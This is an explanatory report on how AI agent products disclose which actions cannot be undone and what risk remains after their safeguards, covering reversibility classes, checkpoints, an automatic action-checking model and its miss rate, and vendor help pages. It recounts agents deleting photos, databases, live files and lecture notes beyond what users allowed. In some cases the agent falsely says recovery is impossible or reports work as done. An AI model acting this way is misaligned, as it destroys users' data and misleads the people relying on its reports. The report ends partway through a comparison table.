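# Telling AI agent users what cannot be undone and what risk remains

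## What are undo limits and residual risk?

An AI agent is an AI system with tools that let it act, for example by running commands, editing files or sending messages. A chatbot only writes replies, which change nothing outside the conversation until a person acts on them. Syracuse University's *Claude Cowork*, a guide to an office-work agent made by the AI company Anthropic, explains that the chat product answers questions about documents that someone uploads, while the agent can read, write, create and permanently delete files in any folder the user opens to it. Users cannot undo some of what an agent does, and the measures meant to stop its mistakes let some through. It matters to anyone who builds, buys or regulates these products whether telling users this plainly makes them more careful, or whether they skip it like other small print.

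### One task, step by step

Suppose a project manager asks an agent to tidy a shared work folder and then email a summary to the team and one client. This is delegation, which means giving an agent a task along with the access and freedom it needs to do it. Here, the agent has access to the folder and the email account, and its freedom is how much it may do before it has to stop and ask.

Companies advertise this kind of job. The sample run in Anthropic's *Organize files across your desktop* sorts more than 180 scattered items into five folders and removes a few empty files and folders. Anthropic's *Our framework for developing safe and trustworthy agents* (2025) describes how an agent told to organize files might delete what it takes for duplicates and rebuild the whole folder structure, which is much more than the user wanted.

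The agent first reads the files, which doesn't change the folder. Then it renames some and moves them into subfolders. If it kept a list of the old names and locations, the manager can put everything back. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three conditions for exact restoration: a full record of the earlier state, the authority to restore that state without anyone else's help, and no outsider who has seen or acted on the change. Moving files within a private folder meets all three fairly easily.

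Undoing an agent's changes is harder in a shared folder because colleagues keep working in it. If the agent rewrites the project's index file on Monday, a colleague adds a paragraph on Tuesday, and the manager restores Sunday's copy on Wednesday, the restore removes both the agent's mistake and the colleague's paragraph. Waghmare and Sufi tested this situation with small files, and restoring the whole file erased the later work in all eight trials. Merging the versions instead kept the other person's paragraph when the two edits did not overlap.

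Next the agent deletes what look like duplicates. If the folder is on Google Drive, Google keeps a deleted file in the trash for 30 days and then deletes it for good, or sooner if someone empties the trash. The thirtieth day is an undo limit, the point beyond which a product's recovery feature no longer restores what the agent changed. (Google does add that it may be possible to recover some files even after that.)

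Whether a deletion can be undone also depends on how the agent deletes. Landymore reported in *Blundering Husband Asks Claude AI to "Organize" Wife's PC* that the investor Nick Davidov asked Anthropic's Cowork to organize his wife's desktop, and it removed a folder holding 15 years of family photos. It had used a terminal command, and the photos were not in the trash. As far as Davidov could tell, they were gone, and he got them back only because Apple's support staff told him by phone about a feature that restores an earlier state of an iCloud account. The case rests on Davidov's own account, and AI Incident Database's *Incident 1441* records it as an allegation. Still, it shows why an irreversible action has to be defined as one whose effects the user cannot restore or make good with the means available.

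Gmail's "undo send" button works for five seconds by default and thirty at most, according to Levine (2023) in *How to undo send in Gmail for up to 30 seconds*. After that, the message cannot be recalled, according to the University of Michigan's *Recall an Email with Undo Send*. A manager who goes for coffee while the agent works will miss even the thirty-second window.

The manager's options depend on what was wrong with the email. If it gave the wrong location for a file, a second email fixes that. Sending the first email was then a compensable action, meaning it cannot be erased but can be partly made good by another action, such as a refund or, here, a correction. *Revisable by Design* (2026) gives a similar definition, in which an action has no exact inverse but a further step can leave things in an acceptable state. If the agent attached the salary spreadsheet and the client opened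 it, no later message helps. *L3M* (2026), which describes a system for running agents, says more generally that undo can restore the agent's own state but cannot recall what the world has already seen.

Users seem to distinguish between actions that can be undone and those that cannot. In *Assistant or Actor?* (Pochampally, An and Chen, 2026), 20 computer science students used an agent for five everyday tasks, including emailing a professor. On five-point scales, the email task had the lowest trust rating (3.10) and by far the strongest wish that the agent would ask first (4.65, against 2.85 or less for the other tasks). Irreversibility may not fully explain these ratings, because the email task was also the only one that reached another person and the one students thought the agent had done least well.

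Irreversible steps like this one are a small share of what agents do. For Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), researchers had the company's model Claude classify nearly a million individual agent actions, and only 0.8%, or about one in 125, looked irreversible. Even so, nearly every task could include one. The tidying job might well take a hundred small actions, with the email as the only one that can't be undone.

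### What the safeguards do

A safeguard is any measure meant to prevent or limit harm from an agent. Approval prompts and automatic checks work before an action takes effect, while checkpoints and backups help afterwards.

With an approval prompt, the product shows the user what the agent is about to do and waits for a yes. Cowork does this before it permanently deletes files, but Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork safely* says this protection does not extend to "computer use", the mode in which the agent clicks and types on the user's screen. A prompt also helps only if the user reads it. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, accept 93% of prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, which also describes people ceasing to look closely at what they approve. This is called habituation, a fall in attention to a repeated warning. The 93% doesn't prove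 habituation, since most of the proposed actions may have deserved a yes. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a related tendency called automation bias, in which people overseeing an AI system often trust it more than they should.

An automatic check replaces the person with a second model. In Claude Code's version, the checking model sees the user's messages and the agent's proposed action, but none of the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot persuade it to allow the action. A fast first pass errs towards blocking, and a slower second pass reconsiders whatever the first one flagged. The check is designed to block actions like one in Anthropic's incident log, which resembles the folder example. A user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (parallel versions of a code project), and the agent set about deleting branches on the shared server, when the user may have meant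 only the copies on their own machine.

Anthropic tested the check on 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped, and it let 17% through. With so few cases, the true miss rate (the share of harmful actions that a safeguard lets through) could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the checking model had identified the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it.

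A checkpoint is a saved earlier state that lets a user undo some, but not all, of an agent's changes. It "is not time travel", as Yang, Pu and colleagues (2026) write in *Task-State Governance*. Claude Code saves a checkpoint before each user request. According to Anthropic's documentation, these checkpoints cover edits the agent makes with its own file-editing tools, but not changes it makes by running terminal commands, nor most edits by the helper agents it starts. By default, the saved copies are deleted after about 30 days. Checkpoints in Kiro, another coding agent, also don't cover changes made by commands, and rolling back a file there discards anything the user has since changed in it by hand. If the agent tidied the manager's folder with terminal commands, a natural way to move many files, neither product's checkpoints would restore the old arrangement.

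A backup is a separate copy, ideally kept somewhere the agent cannot reach. If it is recent enough, it can reverse changes that checkpoints miss, but it cannot undo an email that the client has read. A backup saved the Davidov photos, and Anthropic advises Cowork users to keep backups of important files.

### Two different statements

"This cannot be undone" is a claim about a particular action once it has happened. It is true whether the action was a mistake or what the user wanted. The manager has no reason to unsend a correct email, but still cannot do so.

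"This can still go wrong although we guard against it" is a statement about residual risk. The glossary entry *residual risk* from NIST, the US standards institute, defines it as the portion of risk remaining after security measures. For agents, this means the chance and size of harm that remain when all safeguards are working as designed. For example, a check with a 17% miss rate will miss some cases even when it is working as designed.

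A rough estimate of residual risk is the chance that the agent attempts something harmful, multiplied by the check's miss rate and the size of the harm. Suppose, for illustration, that an agent tidying folders attempts a harmful deletion once in 1,000 jobs. If a check misses 17% of these attempts, a harmful deletion gets through in about one job in 5,900. The size of the harm then depends on whether a backup exists, so the residual risk depends partly on what can be undone.

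The first of those numbers is hard to find. *OSGuard* (2026) reports a test in which an agent reached its goal but broke at least one safety condition in 37.8% of runs. The agent did worst on overwriting and deleting, and added guardrails helped only a little. The test shows what can happen when a hazard is present, but because the researchers planted the hazards on purpose, the manager can't learn from it how often ordinary folders contain them.

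Safeguards can also work as intended and still leave the user with a loss. *Protecting the System, Stranding the User* (Bhatia and Neuman, 2026) describes a hypothetical agent that pays a holding deposit on a rental apartment. The letting agency's own agent then demands a full bank history and biometric identification. A security monitor correctly stops the transaction, but the application lapses and the user loses the deposit.

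Undo limits and residual risk need separate statements because either can be present without the other. An agent might put an invoice in the wrong subfolder on every run, and the manager could move it back in a few seconds. It might attach the wrong spreadsheet to an email only once in several thousand runs, but that mistake could lose the client. A user told only that errors are rare may not think to ask what a rare error would do, and a user told only that sent emails can't be undone doesn't learn how often the agent gets them wrong. The precautions also differ. The manager can have the agent draft an email and then send it personally, which guards against the step that can't be undone. Giving the agent access to fewer folders and keeping a backup help more with the remaining chance of error.

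Either statement can reach the user in two ways. A standing notice is given once or kept in the background, as in terms, help pages or a start-up screen. For example, Anthropic states on its help page for Cowork that the chances of an attack through hidden instructions in something the agent reads are "still non-zero". A point-of-action warning appears just before a particular action and requires the user to answer, as Cowork's deletion prompt does.

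### The worry, and what people expect disclosure to do

People who feel protected by a safeguard may hand an AI agent riskier work than they would have without it. This effect, called risk compensation, cancels part or all of the safeguard's benefit. One proposed remedy is telling users candidly what the safeguard cannot do.

If a check stops five-sixths of harmful actions and the manager then gives the agent six times as much hazardous work, the expected harm is the same as it was without the check. Users do delegate more with experience. Anthropic found that newer users of Claude Code let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while users with some 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users, so they may have changed how they supervise rather than stopped supervising. Bhatia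 and Neuman similarly hypothesize that developers might put less effort into checking what the user meant once recovery becomes easy and reliable.

Those who expect disclosure to correct trust think users misplace their trust because they misunderstand the product. Yang and colleagues argue that offering undo without saying which effects it can reverse invites over-reliance. On this view, a manager who learns that the undo button doesn't cover terminal commands or email will keep the client archive out of the folder the agent is tidying, send the email personally, and leave the rest of the tidying to the agent as before.

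Others expect nothing much to happen. The manager wants a tidy folder, and the notice is in the way. It looks like the thirty-nine warnings before it, so the manager may not take it in, and then its contents hardly matter.

Disclosure might also backfire. If a warning names two irreversible actions, users may assume that everything else is safe. If a company admits to a small risk, they may assume it has the large ones under control and delegate more. Or the warning may frighten people away from tasks the agent does well. It could also give the company a reason to leave a fixable hazard alone, because users have been told about it.

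In principle, one could distinguish these expectations by observing what users delegate. If disclosure corrects trust, users should delegate fewer irreversible and hazardous steps and about as many harmless ones. If users ignore it, neither should change. If it backfires, users should delegate more hazardous steps or fewer useful ones, though their behaviour would not reveal the effect on the company's own effort.

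## Which agent actions can be undone, and can this be known in advance?

Telling users what they can undo helps only if the statement is true, which can be hard to ensure. Some cases are clear, since reading a file changes nothing and an email can't be taken back once a client has read it. But much of what an agent might do to the project manager's shared folder is harder to classify. Whether the manager can get the old folder back depends on which command the agent used, whether a colleague has edited the files since, who may restore the backup, and how many days have passed. The company doesn't know these things when it writes a help page, and the agent knows only some of them when it acts because the rest haven't happened yet.

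### From three categories to five classes

In *From Interaction to Impact*, Zhang, Schoop and colleagues at Apple (2024) set out to describe the consequences of what an agent taps and types in phone apps. They began with three kinds of action: those a user can reverse at once, those that take several steps to reverse, and those that nobody can reverse without outside help, such as a direct bank transfer. They then showed the scheme to 12 specialists in AI, AI safety and user interfaces, who agreed that reversibility was much more complicated than this.

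Whether an action can be undone can depend on how much time has passed and what stage a process has reached. Some messaging apps let a user retract a message for only two minutes, and a buyer can cancel an order before it ships but has to send the goods back afterwards. Reversing an action may also leave traces, such as the editing history of a shared document. The final scheme had five kinds of reversibility and a separate list of what a rollback might leave behind. It also covered whether the user can tell that an action worked. In one example, someone turns off the garden watering by phone, the command fails, and they find out only when the water bill arrives. A two-minute undo window does not help a user who discovers a mistake a month later.

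Two years later, Waghmare and Sufi defined five classes of reversibility, R0 to R4, and tied each to a rule for the agent.

| Class | What it means | Suggested rule for the agent | Example from their registry |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | Nothing outside the agent changes | Go ahead | Reading rows from a database |
| R1, restorable | The user can put back exactly what was there, and no outsider has seen the change | Go ahead, then tell the user | Saving a new version of a code project |
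| R2, compensable | A known further step gives an acceptable result at a limited, known cost | Ask, or stay within a budget agreed beforehand | Adding a table to a database |
| R3, hard to recover | Recovery takes another person, an outside process or open-ended effort | Ask every time | Clearing the list of changes queued for a project's next version |
| R4, irreversible | Nobody can recall or make good the effect | Never act without explicit permission | Overwriting rows in a database |

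An action counts as exactly restorable only if there is a full record of the earlier state, the authority to restore it, and no outsider who has seen or acted on the change. Each condition can fail while the others hold. A log may record exactly who had access to a folder last week, but only an administrator can reinstate that access. A manager may have a complete backup of a confidential document and permission to restore it, but restoring it does not undo the disclosure to people who read it while it was public.

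The remaining rules are cautious. The class of an action depends on its worst effect. A tool that the system doesn't recognise counts as irreversible, as does any deliberate delivery of content to outsiders, even if the sender can later delete the stored message. Waghmare and Sufi make an exception for incidental notifications, such as the automatic email that some services send when a file changes, and they acknowledge that people may reasonably disagree about where to draw that line.

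A class also assumes that the tool does what the agent asked, so the scheme does not cover malfunctions. "Restorable" describes the effects of a particular action and leaves out the chance that something else happens instead, which is part of residual risk.

### How far the labels agree

Agents reach many outside services through tools that other organisations write. The Model Context Protocol is a common standard for connecting agents to these tools. Under it, a program called a server offers an agent tools for tasks such as changing a code project or issuing a refund. A tool's maker can attach hints that mark it as read-only, potentially destructive or reaching into the outside world. The standard cautions against trusting hints from an untrusted source. Waghmare and Sufi looked at how well even trusted hints would work if a product automatically turned them into statements about what can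 be undone.

An initial draft registry, made with help from AI, assigns a class to each of 536 tools on 20 servers. It classifies 333 tools as having no effect and 115 as irreversible, so 57% of the tools that change anything are classified as irreversible. These figures don't show how often agents use the tools. In Anthropic's sample of real agent actions, fewer than one in a hundred looked irreversible.

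Comparable hints were available for 481 of the tools. Classes derived from the hints differed from the registry for 118 of them, about a quarter. Some of these differences were inevitable because the hints cannot mark an action as compensable. To see the effect in practice, suppose an agent must ask for approval before doing anything compensable or worse. If it relied on the hints, it would fail to ask about 20 tools for which the registry requires approval, and would ask about 41 for which the registry does not. The hints marked ten of those 20 tools as read-only, while the registry classed them as irreversible.

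The registry itself may be wrong. To check it, Sufi reviewed a sample of 150 tools, mostly by approving batches of classes that an AI system had proposed. Two payment tools got no rating because there was too little evidence about how they worked. Of the other 148 tools, 75 got the same class as in the registry, 67 got a harder-to-undo class, and six got an easier one.

The review and the registry agreed mostly at the two ends of the scale. The review confirmed the registry's label for 58 of the 68 tools labeled harmless or irreversible, but for only 17 of the 80 rated tools in between. Of the 31 tools labeled restorable, it confirmed one. This is weak evidence about the right labels, since the reviewer was a coauthor working from AI suggestions, and the paper doesn't present the result as an accuracy figure or as independent agreement. But the pattern makes sense, because the middle classes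 depend on circumstances that a tool's description leaves out, such as who will do the recovering and whether anyone outside may have seen the change.

What the agent did earlier can also matter. Opening a web page looks like reading, but an agent that has just read the client archive could include some of it in the address it requests. Waghmare and Sufi applied several approval rules to 2,158 recorded runs of an older model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In 29 of those runs, an attacker's hidden instructions had succeeded and the researchers could identify the action responsible. A rule requiring approval before the agent wrote anything would have stopped 18 of these actions for approval. A rule that also treated web requests as possible leaks once the agent had read data would have stopped all 29. Over 1,209 ordinary runs, this second rule would have produced 1,904 approval requests, only nine more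 than the first. Nobody answered these requests, so the replay can't show how much harm either rule would prevent.

### Trying the undo

One can test whether an action is correctly labeled as reversible or irreversible by carrying it out and then trying to reverse it. Waghmare and Sufi did this with text files, two programs that many developers use, and web browsers.

In the file tests, as with the manager's index file, restoring the whole file erased a colleague's later work, while merging could keep it. But when both edits were on the same line, merging stopped and left the file unchanged. A third procedure restored the file only if nobody had changed it since the agent did. This saved the colleague's work in all eight trials where there was any, but left the agent's mistake for a person to fix.

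Git is a program that stores successive versions of a project's files. The researchers had an agent's tool save a new version and then used the documented command to undo it. This worked in the ordinary case. If a colleague had saved another version in the meantime, the command removed the colleague's version from the top of the history and left the agent's in place, though the colleague's file was still on the disk. If the project was halfway through a merge, which combines two lines of work, the undo restored the files but lost Git's record that the merge was under way. The draft registry had labelled saving a version as restorable, and that label now needs a condition.

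The result with SQLite, a small database program, was more troubling because undoing the agent's work also deleted a colleague's data. The agent's tool added a table, the colleague put a row in it, and the researchers then undid the agent's work by removing the table. The database looked exactly as it had before the agent started, so a check that compared only the before and after states would have counted this as a perfect recovery.

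Another test changed existing database rows. The change took effect before the tool had finished, so the database's rollback command could not reverse it. When the researchers had saved the old values first, they could write them back. Whether the same tool's changes can be undone can therefore vary between users, depending on whether anyone made a copy.

The browser tests checked whether a user's unsaved draft on a web page came back when an agent closed the tab and the user reopened it. Text in a plain box came back in Firefox and in Chromium, the open-source basis of Google's Chrome, but not in Safari. Unsaved text in an editor with formatting, like those on many webmail pages, did not come back in any of the three. The test methods differed somewhat between browsers, so Safari itself may not be the reason for its different result. Still, the tests show that reopening a closed tab restores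 unsaved text in some cases and not in others.

These were all small tests on invented data, usually with two variants of each case, and the researchers chose them to probe particular claims about recovery. They do not claim that the registry is accurate overall, that recovery is generally reliable, or that using their classes would reduce harm in real products. They also do not claim that a draft is lost for good because they could not recover it by the routes they tried, and they did not test two people writing at the same moment. But a few counterexamples are enough to refute an unconditional sentence such as "you can always undo a saved version".

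### What one product's checkpoints leave out

A company should be able to describe its own recovery feature more precisely than other companies' tools, and Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code does describe its rewind feature in detail. If the manager uses Claude Code to tidy the project folder and dislikes the result, they can open the rewind menu, choose one of their earlier requests, and ask to restore the files to how they were at that point.

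The rewind doesn't reverse terminal commands. If the agent used only commands, the menu won't offer to restore files, which gives the manager some indication that the rewind can't undo the changes. The result is more confusing if the agent also used its editing tool. For example, if it moved files with commands and rewrote the project's index with the editing tool, the rewind restores the old index, which lists the files in their old locations, but doesn't move the files back.

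Most edits by helper agents stay in place too. The exception is edits made by a skill, a packaged set of instructions, when it runs in the foreground during the user's own turn. By default such skills run in the background, and their edits stay in place. Few office workers would probably know whether a skill had run in the foreground or the background.

The rewind skips linked files, which are folder entries that point to a file kept elsewhere or give it a second name. It then shows a warning with the number of files skipped. Users can find out which ones only if they turned on a diagnostic log before starting the rewind.

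Checkpoints also normally don't include changes made outside the session, whether the manager makes them by hand in another program or a second Claude Code session makes them at the same time. Anthropic notes an exception when these changes affect the same files as the current session. A rewind might then remove the manager's own later edits along with the agent's, much as in the file tests.

Claude Code keeps the saved copies for only the 100 most recent checkpoints, so in a long session they can disappear well before the 30-day limit. If a user rewinds to a checkpoint whose copies are gone, Claude Code may report that it restored no files. Anthropic describes checkpoints as a way to recover quickly within a session and recommends Git for permanent history.

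Anthropic has documented all of this, so in that sense it is known in advance. But wherever the company puts this information, a manager who reads it still can't tell whether the tidying an agent does tomorrow will be reversible. That depends partly on whether the agent edits files or runs commands, which it decides as it works.

### Wrong in both directions

People who have just lost data tend to ask the agent whether they can get it back. In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, an investor, was building an app with Replit's coding agent. By his own account, posted at the time, the agent deleted his live database although he had told it to make no changes. It then told him a rollback was impossible because it had destroyed every earlier version. Lemkin tried the rollback anyway, and it worked.

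If Lemkin had believed the agent, he might have spent days rebuilding records that he could have restored straight away. An agent can answer confidently about backups without checking them. Its answer may sound like a disclosure from the company, even though nobody there has checked it.

A developer who used Claude Code in September 2026 seems to have had the opposite problem. TechRadar's *‘Do not let programs run commands on your machine’* reported that the agent had deleted 48,218 live files in 103 seconds. The story comes from a detailed Reddit post that has since disappeared, so it is an allegation.

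A developer asked an agent to repair software for analysing stock-options data, and told it to work on copies and leave the live files alone. According to InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026), ten of the eleven repair jobs went smoothly. The last involved rebuilding a test copy of the project. That copy contained 614 Windows junctions, which look like folders but point to another location, in this case the live files. *Un agent IA Claude Code aurait supprimé en seulement 103 secondes* reports that the agent cleaned up with a script it had written. The script followed the junctions and deleted about 55,550 files, when it should have deleted only about 7,300.

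Almost anyone would have expected this step to be harmless, since it was only meant to delete a disposable copy. The developer also had Git, which Anthropic recommends for permanent history, but the deletion reached Git's stored versions too. InternetUA reports that Git could still list thousands of file names but no longer had the contents. SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions* describes the file history as unrecoverable and mentions that other developers blamed the lack of a remote backup. Telling this developer "Your project is under version control" would have been true but misleading. Claude Code's checkpoints would probably not have helped either, because they don't track what a script does when the agent runs it from the terminal.

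William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, had better luck in November 2026. He asked Claude to update the page numbers in some old lecture notes and went to lunch. Tom's Hardware's *Rogue Claude AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* reported that Claude deleted a year of constitutional law notes and his current syllabus, and that the files were later recovered through Dropbox, an online storage service. Sina's *教授法学教授尝试利用Anthropic更新讲义页码，反被AI删除全年课堂笔记* (2026) adds that he recovered every deleted file. PC Format's *„Masz prawo być zły”* (2026) also reports the recovery, but it draws on Tom's Hardware. The accounts agree, but they are not independent and seem to rest on Baude's own statements.

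The two reports differ on what Claude told Baude. In Sina's Chinese version, Claude wrote that the files had not yet been restored, and asked whether Dropbox could bring them back or whether it should attempt a recovery itself. In PC Format's Polish version, Claude wrote that restoring them was impossible. Both are translations of an English message that Baude posted as a screenshot, and the Chinese one fits better with the question about Dropbox. When Baude came back from lunch, the files had not been restored but still could be, so calling restoration impossible would have been false and might have led a less persistent user to give up.

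A statement about undo can do harm by overstating or understating what can be undone. Comparing tool hints with the registry shows both kinds of error. If the registry is roughly right, 20 tools would run without a needed prompt and 41 would trigger a needless one. Waghmare and Sufi's rule of treating unknown tools as irreversible accepts more needless prompts. Before an action, that seems the better error, because an unnecessary question does less harm than a lost archive. But users who keep recovering things that a product called unrecoverable have a reason to disbelieve the next warning.

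A more accurate statement would include its conditions. For the manager's folder, it might be: "You can restore files from the trash for 30 days, but files that the agent deletes with terminal commands may not go there." This is longer than "you can undo this", and someone has to update it whenever the storage service changes its rules. An interface that previews a rollback could reduce how much the user has to read.

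After a loss, caution instead means treating the files as possibly recoverable. If an agent wrongly says they are gone, the user may stop looking for a backup while the trash and saved copies approach their deletion dates. The agent can truthfully report which copies it has checked and which it hasn't.

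## What do agent products tell their users now?

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Microsoft all publish help pages on the risks of their agents and put some warnings in the products. A useful disclosure would name specific actions that are hard to undo, explain what the product's protections don't cover, give a figure for the remaining risk, and suggest what the user can do. It would also appear where the user makes a decision. None of the four companies' main safety pages does all of this.

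### A close reading of Cowork's safety page

Anthropic's *Use Claude Cowork safely* is undated, but it describes changes from October 6, 2026 as already in effect, so the current text probably dates from that autumn. Besides permanent deletion, it lists sending messages and making purchases as examples of actions where a mistake would be hard to undo. For these, Anthropic advises switching to the mode in which Claude asks before it acts. It also advises against scheduling them, because scheduled tasks can run while the user is away.

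The manager could follow most of the advice in a few minutes. Anthropic suggests using a dedicated working folder, backing up important files, and blocking sensitive apps such as banking apps. It also tells users not to expect to check every command, but to watch for signs that something is wrong, such as Claude opening files that nobody mentioned.

In a list of safety measures on the page, Anthropic states that Cowork requires explicit permission before permanently deleting any files. Further down, it adds an exception for computer use, when Claude can delete files through apps the user has approved, even outside the folders the user has connected. A manager who stops reading after the list will wrongly believe that the permission rule always applies. Anthropic's *Get started with Claude Cowork*, also undated and from about the same time, makes the same promise without the exception, although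 new users probably read that guide first.

Anthropic calls the remaining chance of an attack "non-zero". That could mean one in ten or one in ten million, so it can't help the manager decide whether to include the client archive. It also covers only attacks, and Davidov's photos and Baude's lecture notes seem to have been lost through ordinary mistakes. The page's only warning about mistakes is that Claude can sometimes make them.

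According to the last section, users remain responsible for everything Claude does on their behalf. Anthropic lists messages, purchases, scheduled tasks and computer use, so users are responsible for what Claude does in the mode without deletion protection and in tasks that run while they are out. Whatever its legal weight, this means the manager will have to apologise to the client if Claude makes a mistake. Apart from advising users to keep backups, the page doesn't explain how to recover from one.

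### Automatic checking becomes the default

Anthropic's advice to switch modes matters more now that the company has changed the default mode for most users. Claude asks before it acts in Manual mode, but in Auto mode it proceeds unless the automatic check blocks the action.

Auto mode started earlier in 2026 as an optional preview for programmers. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* warned that the check might let some risky actions through and recommended using the mode in isolated environments. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, published on August 7, 2026, announced that new sessions on Anthropic's Pro, Max and Team plans would start in Auto mode from August 14. This announcement drops the advice about isolated environments and instead recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to live systems. Anthropic's undated documentation now gives Auto as the starting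 mode for interactive sessions on every plan.

On October 22, Anthropic added that Auto mode would start to become the default the following week in most Claude apps on the same three plans. This brought the change to office workers like the manager. Companies on Enterprise plans mostly still start in Manual. Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) for the apps, which run to November 12, have no entry for the new default, though the *Get started* guide mentions it.

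Anthropic defends the change by arguing that people weren't really reading the prompts. It reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of them (an earlier account said 93%), but reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval. Anthropic also paid 1,053 testers to work through a coding session in which one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of them refused it, while the automatic check blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful. All these figures come from Claude Code, as Anthropic notes, and office workers may respond differently to a question about sending an email.

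Even if the automatic check is safer than a prompt, it replaces only the prompt's role in stopping harmful actions. A prompt also lets the user know that the agent is about to email a client. In Manual mode, the manager would normally see this prompt. In Auto mode, the email goes out unless the check flags it or the manager has set the email tool to "Always ask", an option that Anthropic is still rolling out.

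These products still have some occasions to tell users something. By default, Cowork still asks before permanent deletions, and during computer use it asks before opening each new app. Claude Code shows a notice with a link to the documentation the first time the new default puts someone in Auto mode. In a terminal, this notice appears once. Claude Code also notifies users when the check blocks something, and it goes back to asking them for approval after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. At Gusto, which Anthropic cites as a customer, about 10% of sessions included a block.

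Users get these notifications only when the check catches an action, so they get no message when it misses a harmful one. A user might see several blocked actions, never learn of a miss, and conclude that the check catches everything.

The settings also interact in ways few users would guess. If the manager has set a connected tool to "Always allow", Auto mode skips the check for it unless the connector marks the tool as destructive. Whoever built the connector supplies that label, and similar labels often didn't match Waghmare and Sufi's registry. The *Get started* guide still tells users to review Claude's planned actions before letting it proceed, although in Auto mode Claude often won't wait for them.

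Until September, users had to choose "Cowork" before giving Claude a task of this kind, which was another opportunity to warn them. On September 16, Anthropic began rolling out a version in which any conversation can turn into such a task without the user choosing a mode first. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) had already described this problem in ChatGPT's agent, where users may not anticipate which requests will have real consequences because the same chat box both answers questions and acts on websites. Cowork's first users had at least sought it out. *Anthropic launches Claude Cowork, a file-managing AI agent* (Nolan, 2026) reported that it was initially a research preview for subscribers paying $100 or $200 a month, and that Anthropic told them agent safety was still under development.

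The new default may have taken less away from users than all this suggests, because many programmers had already found ways around the prompts. According to Anthropic, a quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks switched off, and nearly half of active users had written a rule that let some terminal commands run without asking. For these users, Auto mode could add a safeguard without removing any prompts they were still answering. But not every company has moved in this direction. Mistral's *Safety and approvals* describes an office agent that stops for approval before it creates, changes, sends, posts or deletes anything in an outside system.

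### OpenAI, Google and Microsoft

OpenAI's *ChatGPT agent*, a help page with no fixed date, opens with a notice that the agent is no longer available and directs users to ChatGPT Work. The old text below the notice still lists the plans on which agent mode is "currently available" and includes a warning that the safeguards don't eliminate all risks.

The replacement has its own browser, which runs on OpenAI's computers. According to OpenAI's *Using cloud browser in ChatGPT*, updated around October 2026, the company designed ChatGPT to ask for confirmation before actions that could be hard to reverse or that commit the user to something, such as a booking or a payment. This is the clearest example of a product using reversibility to decide when to ask. ChatGPT asks in the chat, just before it acts. OpenAI doesn't explain whether ChatGPT mentions that a booking is non-refundable when it asks,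 or how often it might fail to ask.

The rule is also limited to the cloud browser. ChatGPT may instead use a connected app if the app can do the job directly, and OpenAI's *Managing app permissions in ChatGPT* covers the separate settings for apps. A manager whose agent sends email through a connected app would need to read both pages to know when the agent will ask.

OpenAI puts warnings next to the settings for work on the user's own computer, and its undated guide to permission modes reproduces them. The option to have ChatGPT review its own requests for more access comes with a warning that the review "can make mistakes". The warning for full access describes a significantly higher risk of data loss. TechFinitive's *Should you hand control of your computer to ChatGPT Work?* also found these options in the app's general settings, and likened handing over the computer to giving ChatGPT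 a power of attorney.

OpenAI recommends starting with "Ask for approval", and users have to switch on the other options before they can select them. They see the warning while deciding whether to give up approval prompts, whereas Claude Code users see its notice after the default has put them in Auto mode. But "Ask for approval" gives less protection than its name suggests for a job like the manager's, because ChatGPT can edit files in its workspace without asking. If the project folder is the workspace, those edits could include rewriting the index file.

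Gemini Spark is Google's personal agent. Google's undated *Use Gemini Spark to manage your tasks and workflows in Gemini Apps* lists sending communications, modifying data, making purchases and submitting web forms among the actions that Gemini should ask about first. It warns that the safeguards don't guarantee protection against all risks, and calls the user's active supervision the most important protection.

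Google also tells users to undo what Spark does in Gmail, Calendar, Docs and Drive by clicking the link in Spark's confirmation and making the changes in the service concerned. That works for a calendar entry, but the actions listed after this instruction include forwarding emails, which no later change in Gmail can take back. Google makes no exception for forwarding, so the instruction is misleading about email.

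Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse*, also undated, describes more openly how its safeguards can fail. Google warns that Gemini might complete a purchase without permission, or report that a task is done when it isn't. These warnings are useful because users learn not to rely on the confirmation step or the agent's own report. Google also tells users that they are responsible for Gemini's actions, including unexpected purchases.

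Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* (2025) covers an earlier stage, when someone decides whether to let agents onto a Windows computer. It was published on October 16, 2025 and last updated on December 5, 2025, so it may not describe Windows as it is now. The agent feature is off by default. It gives agents a separate workspace, from which they can get access to six common folders, including Documents and Pictures. Microsoft warns that hidden instructions could lead an agent to leak data or install malware. The disclosure doesn't mention deleted files, sent emails or how to undo anything.

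Microsoft has also changed its advice. *Enable or Disable Experimental Agentic Features in Windows 11*, a guide on a Windows user forum, quotes what seems to be an earlier version, in which Microsoft recommended that people "only enable this feature if you understand the security implications". Microsoft now recommends reading the information and understanding the implications, but no longer makes this a condition for turning the feature on. With the old wording, it at least told people who didn't understand the risks to leave the feature off. Anthropic and Google tell users that they are responsible for what the agent does, which doesn't help them decide whether to start using it.

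Windows also shows a warning when someone switches the feature on. Windows Report's *Microsoft Confirms Windows 11 Agentic Features Comes With Security Risks* quotes the warning that the features "may impact the performance or security of your device". The timing is good, but a user couldn't tell from this that an agent might empty a folder. Other people who use the computer might not see the warning at all, because only an administrator can turn the feature on, and doing so turns it on for everyone.

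| Disclosure and date | Names actions that are hard to undo | Explains where protection stops | Figure for remaining risk | Advice | Where users see it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Cowork safety page (undated, probably autumn 2026) | Deletions, messages, purchases | Yes, including computer use | None | Detailed | Help article, with a prompt before deletions |
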